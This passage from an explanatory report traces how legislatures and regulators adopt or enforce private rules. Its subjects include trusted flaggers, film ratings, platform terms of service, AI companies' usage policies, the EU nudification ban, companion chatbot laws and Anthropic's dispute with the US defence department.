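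The programme drew little attention until 2014, when the *Financial Times* reported that British security officials had special permission to police YouTube. Google explained that the officials were ordinary members of the programme. Engadget reported that it had about 200 members, including people and organisations, and that fewer than ten were government agencies. Members could flag up to 20 videos at once, but only YouTube's staff could remove them.

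The EU adopted the term in stages. In the 2016 code of conduct on hate speech, the companies and the Commission used the term "trusted reporter". By September 2017 the Commission was using "trusted flaggers" in its communication on illegal content. In March 2018 it issued a recommendation that defined a trusted flagger as a person or body that a hosting company considers to have particular expertise, so the company still decided whom to trust. The switch from "reporter" to "flagger" suggests borrowing from YouTube, though the Commission may have picked up the term as general industry jargon by then.

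### A status that a regulator grants

Article 22 of the DSA moved that decision from the platforms to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. Every online platform must honour the status the Coordinator awards, unless the company is small enough to be exempt. YouTube still runs its own scheme under a new name, Priority Flagger. The table compares the criteria in Google's *About the YouTube Priority Flagger program* with the legal criteria, as summarised in *Trusted flaggers* by Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

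| | YouTube's Priority Flagger programme | Trusted flagger under the DSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints | YouTube, "at our sole discretion" | The regulator of the member state where the applicant is established |
| Who can apply | Government agencies and non-governmental organisations | Any entity |
| Expertise | In at least one area of YouTube's policies | In detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content |
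| Other conditions | Frequent, accurate flags; training by YouTube; a non-disclosure agreement | Independence from platforms; diligent, accurate and objective notices |
| What it covers | Breaches of YouTube's own rules, worldwide | Content that is allegedly illegal in the EU |
| Reports owed | None listed | A public report at least once a year, counting notices by platform, type of content and outcome |

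YouTube has its Priority Flaggers sign a non-disclosure agreement and trains them in its own rules, whereas the law requires trusted flaggers to publish their figures and be independent of the platforms. A company that receives many imprecise or poorly supported notices from a trusted flagger cannot drop it on its own. The company has to take the evidence to the regulator, which can suspend the flagger's status while it investigates and then revoke it.

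Both schemes offer the sender only a quicker decision. Platforms must decide on a trusted flagger's notices "without undue delay" but can reject them. Google's *View our partner programs* describes Article 22 as consistent with the company's voluntary work and separate from it, and Google's comparison of the schemes lists a different reporting channel for each. A child protection charity with both kinds of status would therefore use one form for a video that breaks German law and another for a lawful video that breaks YouTube's rules.

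Voluntary trusted flagger schemes remain common. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that a study for the Commission found 47 of them, including 31 run by platforms. The EU copied the term and made priority review compulsory, but companies still choose their own flaggers for content that their rules forbid and the law does not.

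### Trusted flaggers in practice

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven accredited organisations late in 2025, when the EU had 46. One organisation had spent six or seven months and more than 200 working hours on its application. The workload then grew while resources stayed the same, and the platforms often had different priorities. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators, and organisations with complaints may have been more willing to reply. But the finding on funding is consistent with Article 22, which creates duties for flaggers and provides no funding. Under YouTube's programme, an organisation could get similar treatment with much less paperwork.

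Government flaggers raise a more serious problem. Recital 61 names police referral units, including Europol's, among the bodies that can become trusted flaggers. This restores part of the referral clause that lawmakers dropped from the terrorist content regulation. However, a trusted flagger must allege that a post is illegal, while a referral needed only a breach of the company's terms. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a constitutional analysis by the legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof, who warns of "censorship-by-proxy" when public authorities flag speech and platforms remove it. The same concern applied to YouTube's flagger programme in 2014, when the public learned from a newspaper that British officials were members. Under the DSA, the public can at least see who holds the status and how many notices they sent.

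*Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) argues that the Act formalises what had been a voluntary, bilateral arrangement. Terms such as "objectively" still leave the 27 member states room to apply different standards. On 29 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking trusted flagger status, and took comments until 10 July.

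## Film ratings and terms of service: laws that point to private rules

The Digital Services Act moved the choice of trusted flaggers from platforms to regulators. Some legislatures have instead passed laws that refer to rules a private body writes or applies. American judges ruled on such laws decades before social media, when a state and a city tried to enforce the film industry's ratings.

### Film and game ratings

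The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the trade association of the big Hollywood studios, introduced its ratings in 1968. *Motion Picture Ratings in the United States* lists the original four: G for all ages, M for "parental guidance suggested", R for films that children under a certain age could see only with a parent or guardian, and X for films closed to anyone under seventeen. No law requires studios to submit their films, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and cinemas choose to check ages at the door.

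Earlier in 1968, in *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Supreme Court had struck down as too vague a city's standards for classifying films as unsuitable for young people. The industry's ratings now gave legislatures a classification they could adopt instead of writing their own.

Pennsylvania amended its penal code to rely on the MPAA's ratings in deciding which films were suitable for family audiences. The MPAA sued, and in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970), three federal judges in Philadelphia held the amendment unconstitutional. The association's raters had no defined criteria, so a cinema owner who risked prosecution could not know in advance what the law forbade.

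Kenosha, Wisconsin, passed an ordinance that used the ratings to keep minors out of adult films. The city also set up a board of appeals that included the president of the city council and the chief of police. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970), a federal court blocked the ordinance because a private agency was deciding what the city's children could see, and the city could not say what standards the agency applied, if any.

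The MPAA later renamed M and replaced X with NC-17. It also added PG-13 in 1984, after Steven Spielberg complained that PG was too broad for the violence in films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. If a criminal law had depended on the ratings, the MPAA, a private trade association, could have changed the law's effect without a vote by legislators.

A Minnesota law on video games failed for a different reason. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, an industry body, labels games M for players aged 17 and over and AO for adults only. Minnesota's law fined anyone under 17 up to $25 for buying or renting a game with either rating. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Swanson* (2008), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, treated games as protected speech. It accepted that the state had a compelling interest in children's psychological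 well-being, but found that Minnesota had not proved that violent games harm it. Clearer rating criteria would not have saved the law, because a legislature that adopts a private body's judgement about speech still has to justify the restriction.

In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The law used its own definition of a violent game instead of the industry's ratings. The Court treated those ratings as a reason to reject the law, because shops already refused most sales of M-rated games to children and the law would add little.

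These rulings reflect the First Amendment more than any general objection to private ratings. Britain makes it an offence to sell a video game to a child younger than its age rating, which a designated private body issues.

### Britain drops a list and enforces the terms instead

A legislature can also point to rules that the regulated company writes for itself. This largely avoids the problem in the film cases, because the law penalizes the company that wrote the rule.

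Britain arrived at this design through a political compromise. The Online Safety Bill originally let ministers list kinds of lawful content that were harmful to adults. Large platforms would have had to state in their terms of service how they would treat each kind. They could have left the material up, but opponents expected the list to push them towards removing it. In late 2022 the government dropped these clauses for adults and kept the ones for children.

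In their place, the Online Safety Act 2023 imposes two duties on the largest services. If a platform's terms say it will remove a particular kind of content, or ban the people who post it, the platform must run proportionate systems to do so. It must also avoid removing posts or banning users except as its terms allow, with exceptions for illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom left the extra duties on the largest services to the last phase of its timetable, after illegal content and children's safety.

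Monica Horten criticised the change in the Open Rights Group's *State enforcement of big tech terms* while the bill was still in Parliament. The clauses did not define "a particular kind" of content, so companies could restrict whatever they liked as long as their terms mentioned it. Horten expected ministers to press companies privately to add restrictions on material the government disliked, which Ofcom would then enforce. If a company removed a post, the user could complain only that it had broken its contract, not that it had violated their freedom of expression.

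The fear of private pressure from ministers is reasonable, given how police referrals work for terrorist content. The deleted clauses would at least have required ministers to publish their list in regulations. But under the new duties, a company that gives in to a minister's request cannot remove the posts until it has changed its public terms.

### California's category reports

California tried something closer to the British clauses that the government abandoned. Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587), enacted in September 2022, covers social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The legislature named the topics, and each company had to report twice a year whether its terms defined them and, if so, how. The topics were:

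- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalisation
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference
- distribution of controlled substances, which a later amendment added

Companies also had to report figures for the posts they flagged under each heading, including how many they acted on, how many people saw the posts before they acted, how many users appealed and how often they reversed their decisions. A court could penalize a company up to $15,000 per violation per day for omitting or misrepresenting required information.

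The law left the content of the rules to the companies. *Content Moderation Requirements for Internet Terms of Service* (2022), the chapter that AB 587 added to the California Business and Professions Code, defines terms of service as the policies "adopted by a social media company" on what users may and may not do. The chapter also copies some of the companies' vocabulary. It defines "actioned", moderators' jargon that Meta uses in its enforcement reports, and lists "demonetization" and "deprioritization" among the possible actions. Its paired headings, such as "extremism or radicalization", do not match any major platform's rulebook as closely.

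X sued in September 2023, and federal district judge William Shubb refused to suspend the law that December. He applied the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. Under that test, a state can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. Judge Shubb thought a company's existing policies fitted this description, even if they concerned controversial subjects.

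In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel reversed the decision. Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the category reports were not commercial speech, because they did not advertise anything or set out the terms of a sale, and they made a company describe its practices in the state's language. He wrote that a report might reveal, for example, whether a company regards slogans from campus protests as hate speech or posts about election fraud as misinformation. The state could not normally compel a company to disclose such views.

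The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California had not argued that AB 587 could pass this test. The panel suggested that the state could have told consumers enough by, for example, making companies disclose whether they moderated a category without making them define it, but it did not promise that such a law would be constitutional.

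The reasoning is stronger for some parts of the law than for others. Large platforms already publish their definitions of hate speech or harassment, so sending the same text to the attorney general reveals no new opinion. Reporting the figures is more intrusive, because a company whose categories differ from California's would have to decide which posts fit the state's. A company with no definition would also have to say so publicly, and the panel noted that it would then face criticism for moderating too little.

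California settled in February 2025. It accepted that the category provisions violate the First Amendment and agreed to pay X $345,576 in legal costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. The court entered final judgment on 4 March, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out* (2025). A spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the state would enforce the remaining provisions.

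| What AB 587 required | After the settlement |
| --- | --- |
| Post the terms of service, with instructions for flagging content and the possible penalties | In force |
| Send the attorney general the current terms and any changes since the last report | In force |
| State whether and how the terms define each listed category | Unconstitutional |
| Describe existing policies on those categories | Unconstitutional |
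| Describe moderation in general, such as the use of software and the handling of user reports | In force |
| Publish figures on flagged posts | Unconstitutional |

### New York's version survives

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act closely follows AB 587, with the same revenue threshold and maximum daily penalty. Its state senate sponsors introduced it in January 2023, before X sued California, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, three months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hatred, helped write it, as advocates did with laws on intimate images.

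The Act took effect on 19 June 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the attorney general opened the reporting portal on 1 October, and the twice-yearly reports were first due on 1 January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that X had sued two days before the Act took effect, calling it a "carbon copy" of the California law. Two of the Act's legislative sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, answered that X was using the First Amendment as a shield against accountability.

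On 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit. He held that the reports contain factual information reasonably related to New York's interest in helping people choose which social media to use. He compared them to calorie counts, writing that Burger King and the salad chain Sweetgreen make different choices about what to sell, yet "the disclosure of calorie information remains purely factual". Stempel explains in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (2026) that the dismissal is with prejudice, so X cannot amend its complaint. Only a successful appeal could revive the case.

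Judge Cronan and Judge Shubb read nearly the same provisions in the same way, but the Ninth Circuit panel read them differently. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so judges there do not have to follow that court. The calorie comparison works for the written policy, since what a company's terms contain is a fact. It is weaker for the figures, because platforms do not share a definition of extremism the way laboratories share a definition of a calorie.

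Under the settlement, California cannot demand the category reports. The same companies must still file them in New York, so Californians can learn the same information from the New York reports.

### Why a company might promise less

Suppose two platforms moderate identically and both miss some posts that glorify eating disorders. One platform's terms state that it removes such posts, while the other's state that it may remove anything it considers harmful. Under a law that enforces the terms, only the first platform can be penalized for the posts it missed. It could reduce that risk by paying for better moderation or by deleting the statement from its terms.

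In general, a written promise is worth keeping to a company only while its benefits exceed the cost of fulfilling it plus the expected penalty for falling short. If B is the benefit, C the cost of enforcement, p the chance that a regulator proves a failure and F the fine, the company keeps the promise as long as

B > C + p × F

A law that makes promises enforceable raises F from close to nothing. A company can then lower p by moderating better, which raises C, or by wording its promises vaguely, which costs almost nothing. The same calculation applies to any law that holds a company to its own documents, including California's SB 53, which covers AI developers' safety frameworks.

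The British duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to make few of them, and the duty to remove posts only as the terms allow gives them a reason to claim broad powers. A sentence such as "we may remove any content at our discretion" would satisfy both duties. Parliament anticipated some of this, and the Act requires terms on removal to be applied consistently and to be detailed enough for users to be reasonably certain whether a removal would be justified. That makes it harder for companies to rely on vague terms, but nothing in these duties stops a company from deleting a rule altogether.

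Eric Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief against New York's law, expects the same response to what is left of AB 587. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, he predicts that most services will comply with "vague and unhelpful generalities". He writes that if he were responsible for compliance, he would leave detail out of the terms to avoid breaching them by accident.

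This forecast comes from a committed opponent, and the evidence for it is thin. Platforms have cut back their rules in recent years, but apparently for reasons other than disclosure laws. X dropped much of its moderation policy after Elon Musk, a self-described free speech absolutist, bought the company in 2022. Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 and presented this as a return to free expression, in a political climate that favoured the change.

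Companies also have reasons to keep their promises specific. Advertisers want to know what their adverts will appear beside. Moderators need detailed instructions, but a company could keep those in an internal manual and publish something shorter, as Facebook did for years. The surviving part of AB 587 could eventually provide better evidence of whether published terms stay specific, because each report must describe every change to the terms since the previous report.

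A legislature can limit the incentive by setting a minimum for what the terms must ban. The EU's terrorist content regulation does this by requiring companies exposed to terrorist content to ban it in their terms. But a minimum requires a legal definition of the banned material, and the main attraction of pointing to a company's own terms is avoiding such definitions.

### The case for leaving the definitions to companies

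Supporters of these laws argue that the state never has to decide which lawful speech is bad. California made this point in court, noting that a company did not have to adopt any of the listed categories and that one without a misinformation policy could report that it had none. The Ninth Circuit called this immaterial to whether the reports were commercial speech. AB 587 still differs from a law that bans misinformation, because it does not let officials order a company to remove a post. However, the state does influence the debate by choosing the topics. A legislature that wanted platforms to remove less could have required reports on the suppression of religious or conservative opinion.

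The defence depends heavily on how little a law requires, as New York's Hateful Conduct Law shows. The state passed it after a gunman murdered Black shoppers in Buffalo in 2022. Unlike the Stop Hiding Hate Act, it defines hateful conduct itself, as using a social network to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" people because of race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. Networks must give users a way to report such conduct and publish a policy on how they respond. They face penalties of up to $1,000 a day if they knowingly fail to comply.

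Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog, and other plaintiffs challenged the law, and a federal judge suspended it. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit concluded that the law would be constitutional if a platform could comply without adopting the state's definition. It asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether a platform could do so.

In June 2026 the Court of Appeals ruled, by four votes to three, that a button for "any complaint, whatever its nature" is enough to comply with the Hateful Conduct Law. A network need not tell the person who complained what happened, and it can comply by publishing a policy of removing nothing. The dissenters objected that this reading took hateful conduct out of the law. As Mann and Polster explain in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (2026), the dissenters' reading would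 probably have led the Second Circuit to find the law unconstitutional. The case has returned to the Second Circuit, which Mann and Polster expect to let the law take effect.

An American law that relies on the state's definition of hateful speech is therefore likely to fail in court, while one that accepts whatever the company writes may survive but achieve very little. The Stop Hiding Hate Act falls between the two because it lists topics without defining them, which is why courts disagree about it.

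In *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* (2024), Gilad Mills proposes that users, rather than regulators, enforce platforms' obligations by suing for breach of contract. Courts would hold platforms to duties of fairness and diligence. Mills argues that users give platforms their data and attention in exchange for the service, in an ongoing relationship that the written terms can never fully describe. A company could not escape these duties by deleting a sentence from its terms, which reduces the incentive to promise less. A "platform judgment rule" would protect moderation decisions made in good faith, with adequate information and without bias.

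American courts would have to depart from their past rulings to accept this. Users have lost dozens of lawsuits over deleted posts and closed accounts, often because the terms let the company remove whatever it likes or because Section 230 protects its decision. Mills thinks judges have read that protection too broadly and that Congress did not mean it to excuse broken contracts. Even if judges agreed, they would still have to decide case by case what fair moderation requires, with only the company's own terms and conduct to start from.

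## AI usage policies: prohibited uses and the laws that resemble them

AI companies' usage policies govern private use as well as public posts, so they need some categories that social networks never had to write.

### What the companies prohibit

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is much shorter and dates from December 2024. Meta attaches a policy to each family of its publicly downloadable Llama models, and the table uses the *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.

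| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimate images without consent | Banned, along with tools designed to make them | Banned | Banned | No separate rule |
| Suicide and self-harm | No promoting, facilitating or glamorising | No promoting or facilitating | No facilitating | No promoting or facilitating |
| Sexual content about adults | Banned, including erotic chat | No general ban | Banned if made for pornography or gratification | Bans sexual solicitation |
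| Weapons | No design, production or operation | No development, procurement or use | Only as illegal or regulated goods | Bans guns, illegal weapons and all military uses |
| Automated decisions on jobs, credit or housing | A qualified person must review them, and the individual must be told | A human must review them | A human must supervise harmful ones | Bans discrimination and other unlawful conduct |

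Many of these headings are similar to those in Facebook's content rules. Anthropic bans building tools for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a phrase Facebook introduced in 2018. The new categories mostly concern what a model can help someone do. An AI company needs a rule for customers who want help designing a pistol, as well as the rule a social network needs for posts that offer one for sale. Anthropic also has rules on power grids and on robots that move through shared spaces, and OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to train competing models.

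*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI from November 2025. Only four of its fifteen categories appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the service itself. Only Anthropic named critical infrastructure, and only Anthropic and OpenAI named weapons. The researchers took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, which favours those two companies. The paper also found companies selling services for uses that their terms treat with caution. OpenAI's terms say that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

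AI companies also make exceptions to their policies. Google may allow an otherwise prohibited use for educational, scientific or artistic reasons. OpenAI approves named partners case by case, and Anthropic can sign contracts with government customers that adjust the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Meta has difficulty enforcing its restrictions on Llama, because people can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where Meta cannot see a breach or suspend an account.

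### AIR 2024: company rules set against government rules

The most detailed comparison of company policies and government rules is now more than two years old. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at American universities and AI safety companies, covers 16 policies from nine developers and eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China. The researchers read every line by hand, extracted each risk it named, and merged those that differed only in wording. They didn't use language models because they might invent entries. They left out companies whose rules were too general, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and documents on when a developer may release a model.

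The result is a hierarchy with 4 categories at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and 314 specific risks at the bottom. Harassment, one of the 45, contains 11 specific risks, including doxxing (publishing someone's private details), threats and trolling. Every company's policy mentioned harassment, but none named more than 6 of the 11 risks. Two policies can therefore include the same category but cover different conduct.

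Four of the 45 categories appeared in every company's policy: harassment, privacy violations, misuse of sensitive data, and other criminal activity. The paper counts seven categories common to all three government jurisdictions, although its text names ten, including automated decisions, discrimination and misrepresentation. Together, the companies' categories were broader than the governments'. The EU's documents mentioned 23 of the 45, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, set mandatory requirements for only 7. Companies named self-harm as a risk, while government texts tended to omit it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned against weakening workers' rights, a risk that no company's policy mentioned.

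This does not show that companies were stricter than governments. The researchers had excluded the vaguest company policies, which made companies look more thorough. Their government documents did not include ordinary criminal law, which already punishes fraud and many kinds of harassment. Usage policies restrict customers, while most AI regulation restricts developers.

Government rules have also changed since 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the EU has amended the AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses these scores and explains that a document needs several sentences of specific description to cover a risk well. The MIT mapping is far larger than AIR 2024,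 but it has no company policies and mostly excludes general laws, so it cannot update the comparison between companies and governments.

### Rules that companies took from the law

AIR 2024 also provides evidence that governments influence company policies. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the categories in China's 2023 measures on generative AI, and they were the only ones to name risks such as disrupting social order. Both companies operate in mainland China and must follow those measures, so they almost certainly adapted their policies to the law.

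American companies have also drawn on European law. Anthropic forbids customers to use biometric data to infer six traits, including "trade union membership", and lists them in the same order as Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI outright. An American company would be unlikely to choose that list independently. OpenAI bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, as Article 5 does. According to its changelog, OpenAI updated its policy on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply, to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws". OpenAI's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* tells customers not to use its services for the banned practices.

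Meta seems to have moved such clauses from one policy to another. Somantix Ledger, a small newsletter that tracks changes in company terms, reported in *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* (2026) that Meta had deleted six prohibitions modelled on Article 5 from its global AI terms. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported six such prohibitions in Meta's global acceptable use policy.

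In these cases companies copied the law, which extends its reach. Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to AI in the EU, but Anthropic's policy applies to its customers everywhere, so a company in Texas that uses Claude has a contractual duty whose wording came from EU legislators. A researcher who later found the same words in a Texas statute could easily mistake Anthropic for their source.

### AI tools that make sexual images of real people

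AIR 2024 found a specific ban on non-consensual nudity in the policy of only one of the nine developers, Stability AI, which makes image generators. Companies that offered only text models had less reason to include one. In September 2024 the White House announced voluntary pledges, with no penalty for breaking them, from Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models against producing sexual images of people without consent, and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate.

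Google named the harm in its policy that December. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the update added no new rules and such images were already forbidden. OpenAI and Anthropic now name the harm too, and Anthropic's ban on "tools designed to produce it" covers a customer who uses Claude to code a nudify app.

The EU banned nudify tools after company safeguards failed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, that did not include such a ban. Weeks later, Grok produced a flood of sexualised images. Davidson and colleagues point out that the images kept appearing even though xAI had said it would suspend users who made them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council added one to its negotiating position and Parliament added its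 own version. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, with leading the effort.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final text of a ban on AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the exception for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

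According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the May agreement on the ban covered systems sold to make such images and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The second category matters most for general AI companies, because a developer whose image generator will undress a stranger's photograph on request cannot defend itself by saying it built the product for advertising. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also interprets the ban as extending beyond purpose-built tools. Ordinary editing remains legal, because a change counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or alters the sexual activity shown.

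Little of the ban's wording came from AI companies, which use the terms "non-consensual intimate imagery" or "content". "Intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities" appear in the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise sharing such material without consent. The first four conditions for consent come from EU data protection law. The requirement for safety measures is closest to company practice, since five companies had already promised to test for these outputs. The ban is only partly a case of mandating, because its definition comes from earlier EU law. The pledges may have persuaded legislators that precautions were feasible, but the timing suggests that Grok was a much larger cause of the ban.

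Governments elsewhere have relied on other kinds of law. The US Take It Down Act punishes people who publish non-consensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them, but it does not ban the tools that make them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen nudify sites in August 2024 under unfair competition laws. Britain had already made it a crime to create such images, and in December 2025 it announced that it would also ban the tools.

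The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the ban is likely to change the behaviour of large AI companies sooner than that of the site operators, who have no reputation to protect.

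### Self-harm, minors and companion chatbots

AIR 2024 found that company rules on self-harm came before most AI legislation on the subject. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies prohibit customers from using their models to promote suicide or self-harm. These rules were written for cases such as a person generating posts that encourage eating disorders. They are a poor fit for a distressed teenager who confides in a chatbot, because the teenager needs help and the harmful words may come from the model.

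Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, made this difference urgent. In October 2024 the mother of a fourteen-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots he had used heavily. At that time the company announced measures including a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention helpline, a notice after an hour-long session, and clearer reminders that the characters were not real people.

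California's Senate Bill 243, introduced in January 2025 and signed that October, made similar measures compulsory from 1 January 2026. Under this law, the operator of a companion chatbot must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, where a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services;
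- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

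Search engines and social networks commonly showed helpline notices long before companion chatbots existed, and Character.AI introduced its reminders before the bill, so the legislature required what companies had already begun to do. The law takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from section 2256 of the federal criminal code, and the industry's four categories of child abuse images are based on the same section. The duty to disclose that a bot is a bot has a precedent in a 2018 California law on bots used in sales and elections.

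The three-hour interval may have come from New York's law on AI companions, enacted in May 2025 and in force from November, which also uses three hours. It probably did not come from Character.AI, which used one hour. This is a case of mandating in which the practice came from companies and the vocabulary from existing law.

The law's rules for minors apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, so an operator that never checks ages has fewer duties. The American reporting law on child abuse images has a similar gap. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, withdrew its support for the bill after late amendments. A break reminder every three hours is a mild response to a service designed to hold a child's attention. The crisis protocol, which applies to users of all ages, seems more likely to help.

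Later laws and proposals go further. Washington passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 that requires hourly reminders for minors. In the US Senate, the GUARD Act, introduced on 28 October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Lawsuits and earlier criticism had already given it reasons to do so, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company was leading legislators or trying to pre-empt them.

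OpenAI's November 2026 policy is more detailed than California's law in some respects. It forbids promoting unhealthy dieting to minors, shaming their bodies, encouraging them to take part in dangerous challenges, and engaging in violent or sexual roleplay with them. Anthropic requires any consumer chatbot built on its models to disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. If a future statute repeats OpenAI's list of harms to minors, comparing the drafting dates could show which came first.

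### Anthropic and the US defence department

The third candidate concerns the limits on military use in Anthropic's dealings with the American government. Anthropic's public policy forbids weapons work, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent. Government customers can negotiate looser terms, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted on keeping two bans, one on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

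The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected governments and the laws that bind them should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should not be able to veto operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February 2026. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Officials can already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

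The dispute then moved quickly:

1. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk, a status intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.
2. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate statutes.
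3. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her while the case continued. Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects.
4. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case.

These were interim rulings about how the government had treated a supplier. Neither gave Anthropic's two limits any legal force, and a final victory for the company would not do so either. The government could still choose another supplier.

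A clause allowing "any lawful use" works in the opposite direction, with the law setting the limits of a private contract. If officials reinterpret a surveillance statute to allow more, the contract also allows more without being renegotiated. The department is right that a private company is an odd place to settle such questions. But its argument assumes that the law has settled them, which Amodei disputed, so it supports legislation better than it supports dropping the limits.

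In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the defence department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions match Anthropic's limits, and the bill appeared within weeks of the dispute over those limits, so the company very probably influenced what the bill covers.

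These ideas are older than the company's terms. A defence department directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and American limits on domestic surveillance go back to the Fourth Amendment and the intelligence laws of the 1970s. A statute like the bill would use concepts the state had already developed to turn a company's contractual demand into a legal duty on the customer. That is closer to mandating than to copying, though, unusually, the law would bind the government that had rejected the company's terms.

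OpenAI's policy has moved towards similar limits. Besides requiring approval for national security work, it now refers to separate principles that restrict the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Customers must also preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can still revise their rules or grant exceptions, which is why the bill's supporters want the limits written into law.

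## Frontier safety frameworks: from company documents to statutes

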